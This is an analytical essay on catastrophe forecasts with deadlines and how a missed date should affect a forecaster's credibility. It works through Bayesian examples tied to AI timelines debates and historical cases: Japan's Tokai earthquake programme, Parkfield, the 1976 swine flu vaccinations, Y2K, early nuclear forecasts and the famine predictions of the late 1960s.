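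According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly's paper raises significant questions about many of the book's claims. The book no longer provides good evidence that a failed prediction makes people campaign harder. The paper doesn't settle whether cognitive dissonance is real, since psychologists have tested that idea in many separate experiments.

Martin and her closest followers did keep part of their belief. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife, Lillian, ever formally recanted, and the couple and Martin went on studying messages from aliens. Within two years, Martin told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. The Seventh-day Adventists, who hold the same view about Christ's return, grew out of a movement that had wrongly predicted it for 1844. Believers who stop naming a date are less likely to bankrupt themselves by a particular day, but their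 remaining belief is harder to test.

### How much credibility a miss should cost

The same questions came up in the AI debate in late 2026, after several well-known forecasters had moved their expected dates for a transformation to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warned that if 2027 was uneventful, some people would declare these forecasters discredited and use that to dismiss all concern about AI safety. He thought some people were already preparing this argument, partly to discourage others from giving warnings, but he didn't name them.

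Mowshowitz accepted that the forecasters should lose some credibility. He compared them to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election when others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have looked a little worse than his rivals, but it would have been silly to stop listening to him.

How much a forecaster should lose depends on the probability she gave. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that her probabilities are correct and that her warnings are worthless, in which case the true chance of the event is only 1%. She says there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe this year, and it doesn't happen. If her probabilities are correct, there was a 60% chance of that outcome. If her warnings are worthless, there was a 99% chance. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of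 evidence, the probability that she is reliable is now

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.38.

Her credibility has fallen from 50% to 38%. If she had said 95%, the 0.60 would become 0.05 and her credibility would fall to about 5%. An observer who began with more confidence in her would end with more, but the gap between the two forecasts would still be large:

| Probability she gave | Credibility after a miss, starting from 50% | Credibility after a miss, starting from 90% |
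|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 89% |
| 40% | 38% | 85% |
| 70% | 23% | 73% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

The result doesn't depend much on the 1%. If the true chance were 20% when her warnings are worthless, a miss would lower trust in her from 50% to 43% after a forecast of 40%, and to 6% after a forecast of 95%. If Clinton had won, an observer who was undecided between Silver and the forecasters who gave Trump 1% would have lowered their trust in Silver from 50% to 42%.

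So Mowshowitz is right about a single uneventful year if the forecaster gave catastrophe a moderate probability, but he would be wrong if she had been nearly certain. His argument also weakens each time a forecaster repeats the same warning. If she gives a 40% chance of catastrophe in each of six consecutive years and none occurs, her credibility falls from 50% to about 5%, the same as after one failed forecast at 95%.

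Critics can make a forecaster's record look worse than it is by judging her only by the earliest of her predicted dates. As Mowshowitz pointed out, even a well-calibrated forecaster who keeps updating will usually see events happen later than the earliest median date she ever gave.

The calculation also considers only whether the transformation happens in 2027, although observers would learn more than that from the year. If AI research sped up sharply but stopped short of a transformation, the forecasters should lose less credibility than the table shows, and they should lose more if progress stalled.

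A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of catastrophe by a certain year may lose as much trust when the year passes without one as a forecaster who gave 95%, because many listeners will remember only the year. The laboratory results suggest that she should state her probability every time she gives the warning, though Rode and Fischbeck's evidence suggests that fewer people may then hear it.

Even a large loss of credibility doesn't always justify ignoring the next warning. Suppose the forecaster who said 95% and was wrong now gives the same warning about a dam. An observer who puts her credibility at 5% should think there is about a 5.5% chance of a collapse, down from 48% before her first miss. If a collapse would do $50 million of damage, a $1 million patch pays for itself at a 2% chance of collapse. The chance is still well above that, so the trustees should pay for the patch, but they would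 have good reason to refuse her anything that cost more than about $2.8 million.

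## Public programmes built on a dated forecast: earthquakes, influenza and the year 2000

Governments often respond to a forecast with laws, new institutions and national orders for supplies. These are harder to undo than a two-year patch, after which trustees can look at the forecast again. Between 1976 and 1999, Japan and the United States built programmes around two expected earthquakes, a feared influenza pandemic and a known computer fault. The records show fairly well what officials knew when they committed to these programmes.

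### Japan's Tokai earthquake

Great earthquakes strike along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, roughly every 100 to 150 years. The most recent, in 1944 and 1946, left the trough's eastern end unbroken, beside the Tokai region between Tokyo and Nagoya. Tokai last had a great earthquake in 1854. Kiyoo Mogi, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, drew attention to the danger in 1969, as he recalls in *Two grave issues concerning the expected Tokai Earthquake* (2004). The danger became front-page news in August 1976, when a younger colleague, Katsuhiko Ishibashi, argued that the next earthquake would centre on Suruga Bay and extend under the land, where it would do far more damage.

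After Ishibashi's forecast, people in Shizuoka Prefecture, beside the bay, said the earthquake could happen tomorrow. By October the prefecture had an earthquake team and ¥200 million to spend. Many seismologists disagreed with Ishibashi about the timing, and quite a few did not expect the earthquake until the twenty-first century. That November, the official committee of experts broadly accepted his location but said nobody had found any sign from which to estimate a date. Jiro Tomari, a former journalist who has written a history of Japanese earthquake prediction, gives this account in *地震発生予測と大震法および地震防災研究* (2017), the Seismological Society of Japan's collection of articles on forecasting and the law.

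Japan therefore acted on a forecast that the earthquake could happen at any time, with no year by which it should have happened, so a decade without it could not count against the forecast.

Ishibashi also thought that better instruments could detect the earthquake in advance, and few colleagues objected. According to Smith's *Earthquake Prediction in (Modern) Japan*, many scientists in Japan, the United States, the Soviet Union and China believed by the mid-1970s that short-term prediction would soon be possible. Politicians from Shizuoka wanted a law that would let the government stop trains and close factories once scientists raised the alarm. National officials resisted, telling parliament that prediction was still at the research stage. On January 10, 1978, the agency in charge replied in writing that it would amend an existing law instead.

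Four days later, a magnitude-7.0 earthquake near the island of Izu Oshima killed 25 people. After a swarm of small earthquakes that morning, the Japan Meteorological Agency had said damage was possible. Many people mistook this for a successful prediction that the prefecture had ignored. The prime minister ordered a special law, and officials who had called prediction a research project now told parliament they could predict a magnitude-8 Tokai earthquake and that seismologists agreed. Two seismologists testified that a highly reliable forecast would be difficult. Parliament passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act that June. Socialists and Communists opposed it, and some of them wanted scientists to examine first whether prediction was possible.

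Under the act, the Meteorological Agency monitored instruments around the clock. If the readings were unusual, a panel of six scientists would decide whether the earthquake was imminent. If the panel decided it was, the prime minister would consult the cabinet and issue a warning, on the assumption that the earthquake would strike within two or three days. Bullet trains would stop, police would keep cars from entering the region, banks and department stores would close, and schools would send children home. People in places exposed to tsunamis or landslides would have to leave. About 13 million people lived in the area, according to Shizuoka Prefecture's *「南海トラフ沿いの地震観測・評価に基づく防災対応検討ワーキンググループ」概要*. The state did not have to compensate businesses if no earthquake came.

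Mogi, who chaired the panel from 1991, compared these measures to martial law. He thought earthquakes rarely give unmistakable signs, but the panel could only answer yes or no. If the signs were ambiguous, officials would either shut down the region for what was probably a false alarm or wait for certainty and give no warning. From 1987 he asked for a milder "grey" warning, under which trains would slow down while shops, banks and hospitals stayed open. The government refused to act on anything less than a definite answer, and he resigned in 1996.

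### What the Tokai plan displaced

The Japan Times (2017) noted that the government never used the warning system, so its main effects came from the preparations people made or skipped because they expected a warning. In the Seismological Society of Japan collection, Tomari gives the example of Shizuoka's schools. Until 1995, the prefecture thought it enough to strengthen half of its primary and lower secondary school buildings. Officials assumed that a warning would empty the schools before the earthquake, so they needed only enough classrooms afterwards to resume lessons, in two shifts if necessary. If the earthquake had struck without warning on a school day, children would have been inside the unstrengthened half.

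This is misallocated effort, because a stronger building protects people whether or not anyone predicts the earthquake. *南海トラフ沿いの地震観測・評価に基づく防災対応のあり方について* (2017), by a working group of the government's Central Disaster Management Council, estimates that collapsing buildings and falling furniture would kill about 82,000 people in the worst Nankai Trough earthquake. The toll would fall to about 15,000 if the share of houses meeting earthquake standards rose from 79% to 100% and everyone secured their furniture.

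The forecast also brought benefits. From 1980, the national government paid a larger share of the cost of rebuilding schools and welfare facilities in the region, and scientists got a much better network of instruments. But planners ignored the forecast when deciding where to build a nuclear plant. In May 1970, seven months after Mogi had raised the danger, a power company applied to build one at Hamaoka, near the centre of the expected rupture. The government approved it that December and approved a fifth reactor there in 1998. The exact date of the earthquake hardly mattered for this decision. Reactors run for decades, so an earthquake due at some point in the next half-century was a good reason to build elsewhere. Mogi wrote that neither the company nor the government had ever asked his opinion.

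Meanwhile, destructive earthquakes struck elsewhere. In January 1995, one killed about 6,400 people in and around Kobe, well outside the Tokai region. More than 80% of the victims died when houses and other structures collapsed on them. Tomari argues that the publicity about Tokai led people elsewhere to believe that great earthquakes happened only there, or that scientists would predict them, and so to neglect their buildings. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many more homeowners in Kobe would have strengthened their houses if they had never heard of Tokai. Within the year, Parliament responded to the earthquake by passing a law to fund earthquake protection throughout the country.

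In March 2011, a magnitude-9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan caused a tsunami that left about 18,000 people dead or missing. Naoji Koizumi, another contributor to the Seismological Society of Japan collection, recounts how pupils at a school in Kamaishi survived. They had received no information about a tsunami, but they ran for high ground as soon as they felt the strong shaking, then climbed further when they saw the water. The shaking was a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that starts a planned action whenever it occurs, so the pupils did not need a forecast of when the earthquake would come.

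### Giving up on prediction

In *Shake-up time for Japanese seismology* (2011), published a month after the tsunami, the seismologist Robert Geller called on Japan to scrap its system for predicting the Tokai earthquake, a case he had been making since the 1990s. He later set out two conditions that scientists should meet before announcing that a change in underground strain might signal a great earthquake. They should have several published cases, perhaps five, in which such a change led to one, and an established way to tell those changes from harmless ones. He knew of no research that met either condition.

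Earlier warnings had a poor record too. Manabu Hashimoto recalls in *夢から醒める時* (2017) that, as a student in 1978, he went through nine years of bulletins from the official committee of experts and found 19 reports that singled out a place to watch. An earthquake had followed only one of them, and most were so vague that it was hard to say what they had predicted. Earthquakes might still have followed some of the other 18 later, but this record gave no support to a system that would stop trains based on a single judgement.

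Several people thought Geller's conclusion went too far. A disaster official from Kanagawa Prefecture wanted scientists to publish warnings even if no earthquake followed. The Japan Times' *Earthquake advisories can save lives* (2018) also defended the effort to warn people. Koizumi argued that uncertain forecasts could still be useful if residents helped decide how to respond. These replies make a good case for low-cost warnings but not for the 1978 plan, which needed predictions reliable enough to justify closing a region.

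Ishibashi himself wanted to repeal the act. In the Seismological Society of Japan collection, he admitted that his forecast for Suruga Bay had failed, but he thought it too simple to say that prediction was impossible. Before an earthquake in 1930, for example, foreshocks were so marked that the national weather observatory alerted two governors. He wrote that in 1976 he had proposed an experiment, and had assumed that planners would prepare separately for a clear prediction, an uncertain one and a surprise earthquake.

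His account makes it easier to judge the decision by the evidence available in 1978. It was reasonable to prepare for a great earthquake in Tokai, and to pay for instruments when so many scientists expected prediction to work. But the ministries had said only months earlier that prediction wasn't ready for practical use, so it was unreasonable to make no plan for an ambiguous signal, or to leave half the school buildings weak when an earthquake might come without any signal.

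The first big revision came in 2003, after 25 years. It added an intermediate alert, much as Mogi had wanted, and let hospitals and department stores stay open during a warning if their buildings were strong enough. Under a separate plan for the rest of the trough, adopted that December, officials were to revise that plan and the Tokai measures together if no Tokai earthquake had happened in about ten years. In 2013 a government panel found that scientists could not make reliable predictions, and in September 2017 the Central Disaster Management Council working group concluded that the emergency measures had to change. The Meteorological Agency stopped issuing special information about Tokai that November, but the act stayed in force.

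Tomari thought the delay was long because the programme had created groups that depended on it. Universities and agencies had gained staff, and local governments had gained construction money. He also thought the law discouraged seismologists from publishing freely about when the earthquake might happen, even though nobody ordered them not to. If he is right, the programme suppressed some of the research that might have corrected it.

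Under the replacement system, if an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.8 strikes in or near the trough, experts meet to consider whether a larger one may follow. Of 1,368 earthquakes worldwide since 1900 with a magnitude of at least 7, only 24 (about one in 57) were followed within a week by an equal or larger one in the same area. A chance that low would be a poor reason to stop the trains, but it may justify checking an evacuation route. The agency issued the first advisory on August 8, 2024, about two and a half hours after an earthquake off Kyushu. Hirata says in *はじめて発表された南海トラフ地震臨時情報* that the advisory caused some confusion because people did not understand it. The government lifted it a week later, and no great earthquake had occurred.

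Officials still found it hard to publish a less alarming number. The Japan Times (2020) disclosed the minutes of a panel discussing the official 70–80% chance of a Nankai Trough earthquake in the next 30 years. Seismologists had proposed adding a figure of 20%, but one member feared that it would become the headline, and the panel left it out of the summary. According to Tokyo Weekender (2025), the government now publishes two ranges, 60% to 90% or higher from one model and 20–50% from another. The panel said neither was scientifically better but people should pay more attention to the higher one. Either range is high enough to justify strengthening schools in a town on the trough. But forecasters use the method behind the lower range for most other regions, so anyone who compares those regions with the higher range will exaggerate the difference and may neglect them again.

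### Parkfield's forecast with an end date

Parkfield is a tiny town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) predicted the next one within a window centred on 1988, with a 95% probability that it would come before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), this was the first earthquake prediction that the national evaluation council had approved.

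The US Geological Survey (USGS) and the state of California installed many instruments around Parkfield, hoping to record what a fault does before it breaks. They also agreed on a scale of alerts for the local authorities. The location limited the harm a mistake could do, since a false alarm in Parkfield would disrupt life less than one in Los Angeles or San Francisco (LibreTexts, *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*). The experiment reached its highest alert level in October 1992 and again in November 1993, but the expected earthquake didn't follow either alert and didn't occur within the forecast window.

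The 95% forecast was too high on the evidence available in 1985, though its failure alone doesn't show this, since a 95% forecast should fail one time in twenty. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) points out that Bakun and Lindh extrapolated from only five of the six earthquakes, leaving out the one in 1934 because it didn't fit the pattern. The gaps between all six were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. If the gaps follow a bell curve with that average and spread, the chance of an earthquake between the start of 1985 and the end of 1992 was only about 60%.

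Even that assumes that earthquakes on the fault recur at roughly regular intervals. If they instead strike Parkfield at random, on average about every 22 years, the chance of at least one in any eight-year period is 31%. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported as the window closed that Steven Ward of the University of California, Santa Cruz, put it at 32%. He warned that a series of fewer than about ten events tends to look more regular than it is. With data on only five gaps between earthquakes, nobody could have told in 1985 which of these figures was closest, so the forecast should have given a range.

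The decision to put the instruments at Parkfield holds up much better than the forecast. They would be useful whenever the earthquake came, and even a 31% chance of one within eight years made the site a good choice. Evacuating a town for the whole forecast window would have been justified only if the 95% figure was right.

USGS scientists reviewed the forecast and the experiment in 1993. *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994) called the studies behind the 95% figure over-simplified, though it still considered another earthquake likely soon. The instruments stayed in place, and between 1993 and 1998 they recorded signs that the fault was slipping faster, after an increase in earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 5. Anyone expecting the forecast earthquake at any moment could have taken these changes for its beginning.

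The earthquake finally came in September 2004, 38 years after the last, with a magnitude of 6.0. The instruments recorded it in great detail but detected no clear warning sign in the days before. This finding was useful because scientists had rarely had so many instruments in place before an earthquake. It also counted against the assumption behind Japan's warning system, although an earthquake of magnitude 8 might behave differently.

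### The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

In January and February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, came down with influenza. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the affair, told WNYC Studios that the soldier had swine flu, the type of virus that had caused the pandemic of 1918–19. Health officials feared another pandemic the following winter.

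Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in eggs and needed months to make enough for the whole country, so officials wanted a decision by the end of March. On March 24, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would try to vaccinate every American and asked Congress for $135 million. Vaccinations began in October.

But the spring deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Officials could have waited until autumn, when they would know if the virus had spread, to decide whether to give it to anyone. Russell Alexander, one of the government's scientific advisers, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), he raised the idea so mildly that other advisers hardly remembered it. He told them that one should always be "conservative about putting foreign material into the human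 body", especially when the plan covers 200 million people.

A serious argument against storing the vaccine was that influenza can cross a country in weeks, while vaccination takes time. The programme reached more than 40 million people in about eleven weeks. At that rate, reaching 200 million would have taken about a year. People would presumably have come forward faster during a real pandemic, but if officials had waited for a large American outbreak, many would still have caught the virus before they were vaccinated.

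Officials could have decided in March to make the vaccine, and to start giving it if the virus turned up anywhere outside Fort Dix. If it hadn't by September, they could have stored the doses or offered them only to the people at greatest risk. Because the southern hemisphere has its flu season in the middle of the year, they would have seen a full winter's evidence before deciding. By October, nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere.

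The swine flu never reappeared. The government suspended vaccination in December because doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. It also withheld vaccine that high-risk patients needed against another strain of influenza. Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's report that less than two weeks after taking office he had to decide whether to release those stocks. He had commissioned the report to find out what had gone wrong. It listed a growing loss of credibility for the public health authorities among the programme's harms.

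On the evidence available in March, ordering the vaccine was a sensible precaution against a small chance of a terrible pandemic. Promising in the same announcement to vaccinate everyone was a mistake even then, because it gained almost nothing and gave up the chance to learn more. Once the president had made the promise on television, officials who wanted to pause had to explain why he had been wrong.

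In June 1977, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, made one major recommendation, that the health department set points for formally re-evaluating a programme when it has to act on very limited scientific data. Neustadt and Fineberg took this up in *Reflections*, the last chapter of their report, where they urged officials to state at the start what they were assuming and what evidence would change their decision. Without such a statement, a review date may achieve little. In September 1976, after eight months without an outbreak, officials could have said, truthfully, that winter hadn't arrived yet. It would have been harder to use that as a reason to continue if they had written in March that they would store the vaccine if the virus hadn't spread by September.

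### The year 2000 computer repair

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. Everyone who understood this knew that some programs would mistake 2000 for 1900, and on which day, but not how much damage the error would do.

The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites other estimates of up to $225 billion for the United States and between $320 billion and $500 billion for the world. Hundreds of faults appeared when the date arrived, but people fixed most of them quickly. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, a spy satellite worked poorly for a while, and the futures exchange in Hong Kong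 had an outage.

The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but it was not an impartial judge, having spent nearly two years urging people to prepare. Still, there was good evidence before the deadline that much of the work was needed, because an engineer could set a computer's clock forward, see whether the program failed, and repair it. Nobody could run a similar test on a fault line or a virus. Where engineers found and fixed such errors, they helped prevent failures at the New Year, although the lack of failures made their work look unnecessary.

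The evidence was much weaker for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. The correction came before the deadline but too late to save much of the money. Earlier tests on a random sample of chips might have spared some organisations a lot of work.

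Critics of the spending often point to countries that did less and fared just as well. Analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, and none had a major breakdown. This surprised the committee. In its report of early 1999, it had expected no more than "a bump in the road" at home and the most serious problems abroad, and had worried especially about Russian nuclear power and missiles, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

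The worst forecasts for those countries were wrong, but this does not show that Americans would have been safe with the same spending. American systems were more numerous and more closely connected, and some analysts thought that other heavily computerised countries, such as Britain and Denmark, had spent about as much per person as the United States. Countries that started late could use diagnostic tools and methods that Americans had already paid for. Multinational companies also repaired the systems in their foreign offices and pressed their host countries to prepare.

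It is also unclear how little some of these countries did. The chairman of the US president's council on the problem recalled that about 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on it in December 1998, and that perhaps half of the delegates weren't sure why they were there. Six months later, more than 170 countries attended another meeting, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort. Many organisations abroad set their clocks back, which only postponed the problem. Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty over the New Year.

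The countries that spent less may also have hidden some failures. Thirty-two countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). A fairer test would compare organisations that had repaired their software with similar organisations in the same country that had run the same software unrepaired.

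The late starters show that waiting had some value even though the date was fixed, because the tools improved and repairs got cheaper each year. But an organisation that waited for the best tools might have found every programmer busy, and the tools existed only because others had started early. Some of the American money bought lasting improvements. The postal service replaced its information systems, and many organisations made their first accurate inventory of the computers they owned. The Commerce Department thought that part of the spending had brought forward purchases that companies would have made anyway.

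### Whether anyone planned a review

| Programme | Last date in the forecast | Review planned at the start | What prompted the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai | None | None; a ten-year clause in 2003 | Disasters elsewhere, then expert reviews in 2013 and 2017 |
| Parkfield | End of 1992 | The end of the forecast window | The window closed |
| Swine flu | The coming winter | None | A side effect of the vaccine |
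| Year 2000 | January 1, 2000 | Regular progress reports, and a committee with an end date | Tests in 1999, then the date itself |

Parkfield's forecasters had published a window and a probability, so everyone could see in January 1993 that the earthquake was late. Japan's Tokai forecast had neither, and the programme built on it lasted almost four decades. But Japan's officials also had more to lose than Parkfield's scientists, who had only an experiment to defend. Ending the Japanese programme would have meant giving up a law, subsidies and a promise of safety to millions of people. A final date for the Tokai forecast might not have ended the programme on time, but it would have given Mogi and other critics a missed deadline to cite.

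The ten-year clause of 2003 comes closest to testing that, but the result is ambiguous. Naoshi Hirata, who led the 2017 working group, says in the Seismological Society of Japan collection that the clause partly led to the review that began in 2016. But the review began about thirteen years after officials wrote the clause, and by then the 2011 disaster had given them a stronger reason for one.

A review also has to come while there is still something to decide. When the Parkfield window ended, the USGS could still choose to keep its instruments or remove them. By the time the year 2000 arrived and showed who had been right about the repairs, everyone had spent the money. The chip tests were therefore a more useful check, and they should have come a year earlier. The best time to review the swine flu programme was September 1976, when the vaccine had been made and nobody had yet been injected,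 but no one had arranged to make a decision then.

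## Campaigns with deadlines: nuclear war, famine and climate change

The officials behind the Tokai and swine flu programmes could order school repairs or vaccines themselves. Campaigners usually have to persuade someone else to act, and a near deadline can help them do it. The deadline also limits what they can sensibly ask for, since few people will fight for a remedy that would arrive too late.

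### The atomic scientists' few years

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, seven scientists working on the American atomic bomb in Chicago wrote a secret report for the government about what would happen once the world knew of the weapon. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, but it had fewer warheads than the United States until the 1970s.

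The scientists based their demands on the estimate of three or four years. They argued that secrecy couldn't protect the United States for longer than that, because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts. Buying up the world's uranium wouldn't work either, since a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had some of its own. That left an international agreement, which other governments would be less likely to trust if the Americans had just used the bomb on a city without warning. So the scientists proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

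If no agreement was possible, they wanted to keep the bomb secret for as long as they could, because they expected the arms race to start the morning after its first appearance and the United States needed five or six years to build a large stockpile. They also wanted experts to begin studying at once how to disperse American industry and city-dwellers across the country, until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. They knew this would be hard, but it had to start early because the work would be slow and there might be only eight or ten years to do it.

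The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and the scientists took their case to the public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), the first instinct of the administration and Congress was to protect the "secret" of the bomb. The scientists replied that there was no secret, and that no defence would be good enough when a single aircraft could destroy a city.

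Another reason to hurry was that the United States could offer to give up its nuclear monopoly only while it still had one. Time magazine wrote that the American advantage would probably last no more than two or three years, and that American bargaining power fell with every month without an agreement.

In March 1946 the US government published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority, with the United States disclosing what it knew in stages. Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union opposed it, and by the end of the year the talks had stalled.

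That was more than two and a half years before the Soviet test, so misjudging the date was not why the scientists' campaign failed. Soviet physicists had been working on the bomb since the middle of the war, and Stalin might have refused any agreement that stopped them. The scientists had more success at home, where Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946 instead of leaving it with the army.

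### How others got the Soviet date wrong

Most other forecasters expected the Soviet bomb later. The historian Michael Gordin collects their estimates in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Steury (2005) gives the Central Intelligence Agency's estimates in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first bomb appears | 1948–49 |
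| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | November 1945 | Probably 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | A date range | 1950–53 |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | A most probable date | Mid-1953 |

Szilard appears twice in the table because he was also one of Franck's co-authors. Groves knew more secrets than anyone else listed, but his forecast was the furthest off. He knew that the Americans and their allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers.

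The physicists' forecasts came closer, but Gordin doesn't think they understood the problem better. The obstacles Groves focused on, such as the shortage of uranium and the ruin of Soviet industry, were the ones that slowed the Soviet project most. Stalin overcame them in ways the forecasters hadn't allowed for, such as taking factories from eastern Europe and imposing further hardship on an impoverished population. He also had spies inside the American project.

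Interests also affected the estimates. The US Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, favoured an early date for the Soviet bomb. The Navy favoured a late date, perhaps because it feared that nuclear war would make it obsolete. The popular estimate was "five years", and people who gave it in 1945 were still giving it in 1947 and 1949. They could do so honestly because few had specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and "five years" gradually came to mean five years from the time of speaking.

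The CIA did specify the event, but its forecast still got worse. Steury describes it as becoming more precise but less accurate, as analysts narrowed their range of 1950–53 towards 1953. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a quick programme. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Chemists could use calcium that pure to extract uranium metal from ore, and so much of it had no other plausible use. It was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month, far more than the surveys allowed for, but the analysts trusted the surveys. They last repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test.

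The analysts could have corrected this error two and a half years before the test, when they had a measurement that conflicted with their assumption. But they had not written down in advance how large a shipment would make them bring the date forward.

The campaigners had been right about the date of the test, but it did not revive the scientists' plan. It mainly helped the people who wanted more weapons. Four months after announcing the test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

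### Snow's ten years

By 1960 scientists worried that somebody would use the bombs. That year, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told an American audience that they faced a choice between two futures. In one, governments accepted limits on nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing. In the other, without an agreement, the arms race accelerated, and China and several other states had a stock of bombs within six years at most. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," Snow said, calling this future a certainty and the first one a risk.

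Snow was combining two forecasts of very different quality. The first was about how quickly a country could build a bomb, and he could base it on the experience of the several countries that had done so. He also knew that even well-informed people tended to overestimate the time needed. China tested a bomb in 1964, well within his six years, but the "several other states" he predicted did not follow. By the end of 1966 the only other new nuclear power was France, which had held its first test before he spoke.

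Snow's second forecast was about accident, folly or madness, and he had almost no evidence for it. He argued that if enough states make enough bombs, some are bound to go off. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't show when. A 95% chance of an explosion within ten years requires a chance of about 26% each year, and a 99% chance requires about 37%. At 2% a year, the chance over ten years is only 18%. Snow gave no reason to prefer the higher figures. He described the first forecast as having the certainty of engineering and the second the certainty of statistics, as if the two were equally secure.

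No nuclear bomb went off in the 1960s except in tests. Whether this refutes Snow's forecast depends on what counts as an agreement. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all tests except those underground. France and China stayed out, and the American and Soviet stockpiles grew from about 20,000 warheads in 1960 to nearly 38,000 in 1970. Snow's defenders can cite the treaty as the agreement he called for, while his critics can cite the growing stockpiles as evidence that there was no such agreement. A conditional forecast can be falsified only if the forecaster defines the condition as carefully as the event, which Snow did not do.

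A decade without an explosion doesn't prove that the danger was small, either. In January 1961, a few weeks after Snow's speech, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, which failed to explode. The Cuban missile crisis came the following year. If a forecaster had put the chance of an explosion by 1970 at 20%, the absence of one would not have shown that the forecast was wrong.

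A 20% chance of nuclear explosions would have been enough for Snow's argument, since a treaty that removed even part of it would have been worth a good deal of risk. But he would then have had to compare the chance of explosions with the dangers of a treaty that other states might break, which he admitted were real. He avoided this comparison by calling disaster certain.

### Famine by 1975

The monsoon failed in India in 1965 and 1966, and the country got through the shortages with American grain. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted that by 1975 there would be more hungry countries than the United States could feed. They argued that populations in poor countries were growing faster than harvests and that no new farming method could spread in time.

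In *Famine 1975!*, William and Paul Paddock proposed that the United States choose which countries to feed, as army doctors sort the wounded after a battle. They argued that countries such as Pakistan and Tunisia should get food because it could save them. They thought Libya and the Gambia would manage without it, and that India, Egypt and Haiti were beyond saving and should get nothing.

This argument depended on the date. If famine is eight years away and nothing can raise harvests before then, grain sent to India only postpones deaths. The same grain could keep people alive until harvests grow if there is time to improve farming.

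Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, reached a larger audience with *The Population Bomb* (1968). He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) quotes this sentence as an example of an alarmist deadline. Ehrlich supported the Paddocks' system. He also thought the United States should have pressed India to carry out a proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children, and should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments to help.

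Famines in the 1970s, including those in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed millions of people, but not hundreds of millions. India, the most important country the Paddocks had judged hopeless, had no famine close to the scale they expected. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, after farmers began planting new high-yielding varieties. A later edition of Ehrlich's book moved the predicted deaths to the 1970s and 1980s.

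The warnings may have drawn some attention to farming, but they came too late to have done much more to prevent the predicted famine. India bought 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, before either book appeared. President Lyndon Johnson had already begun releasing grain to India a little at a time, to press its government to invest in agriculture. This was harsh, and Indian officials resented it, but it was meant to make India able to feed itself. The United States never adopted the Paddocks' list.

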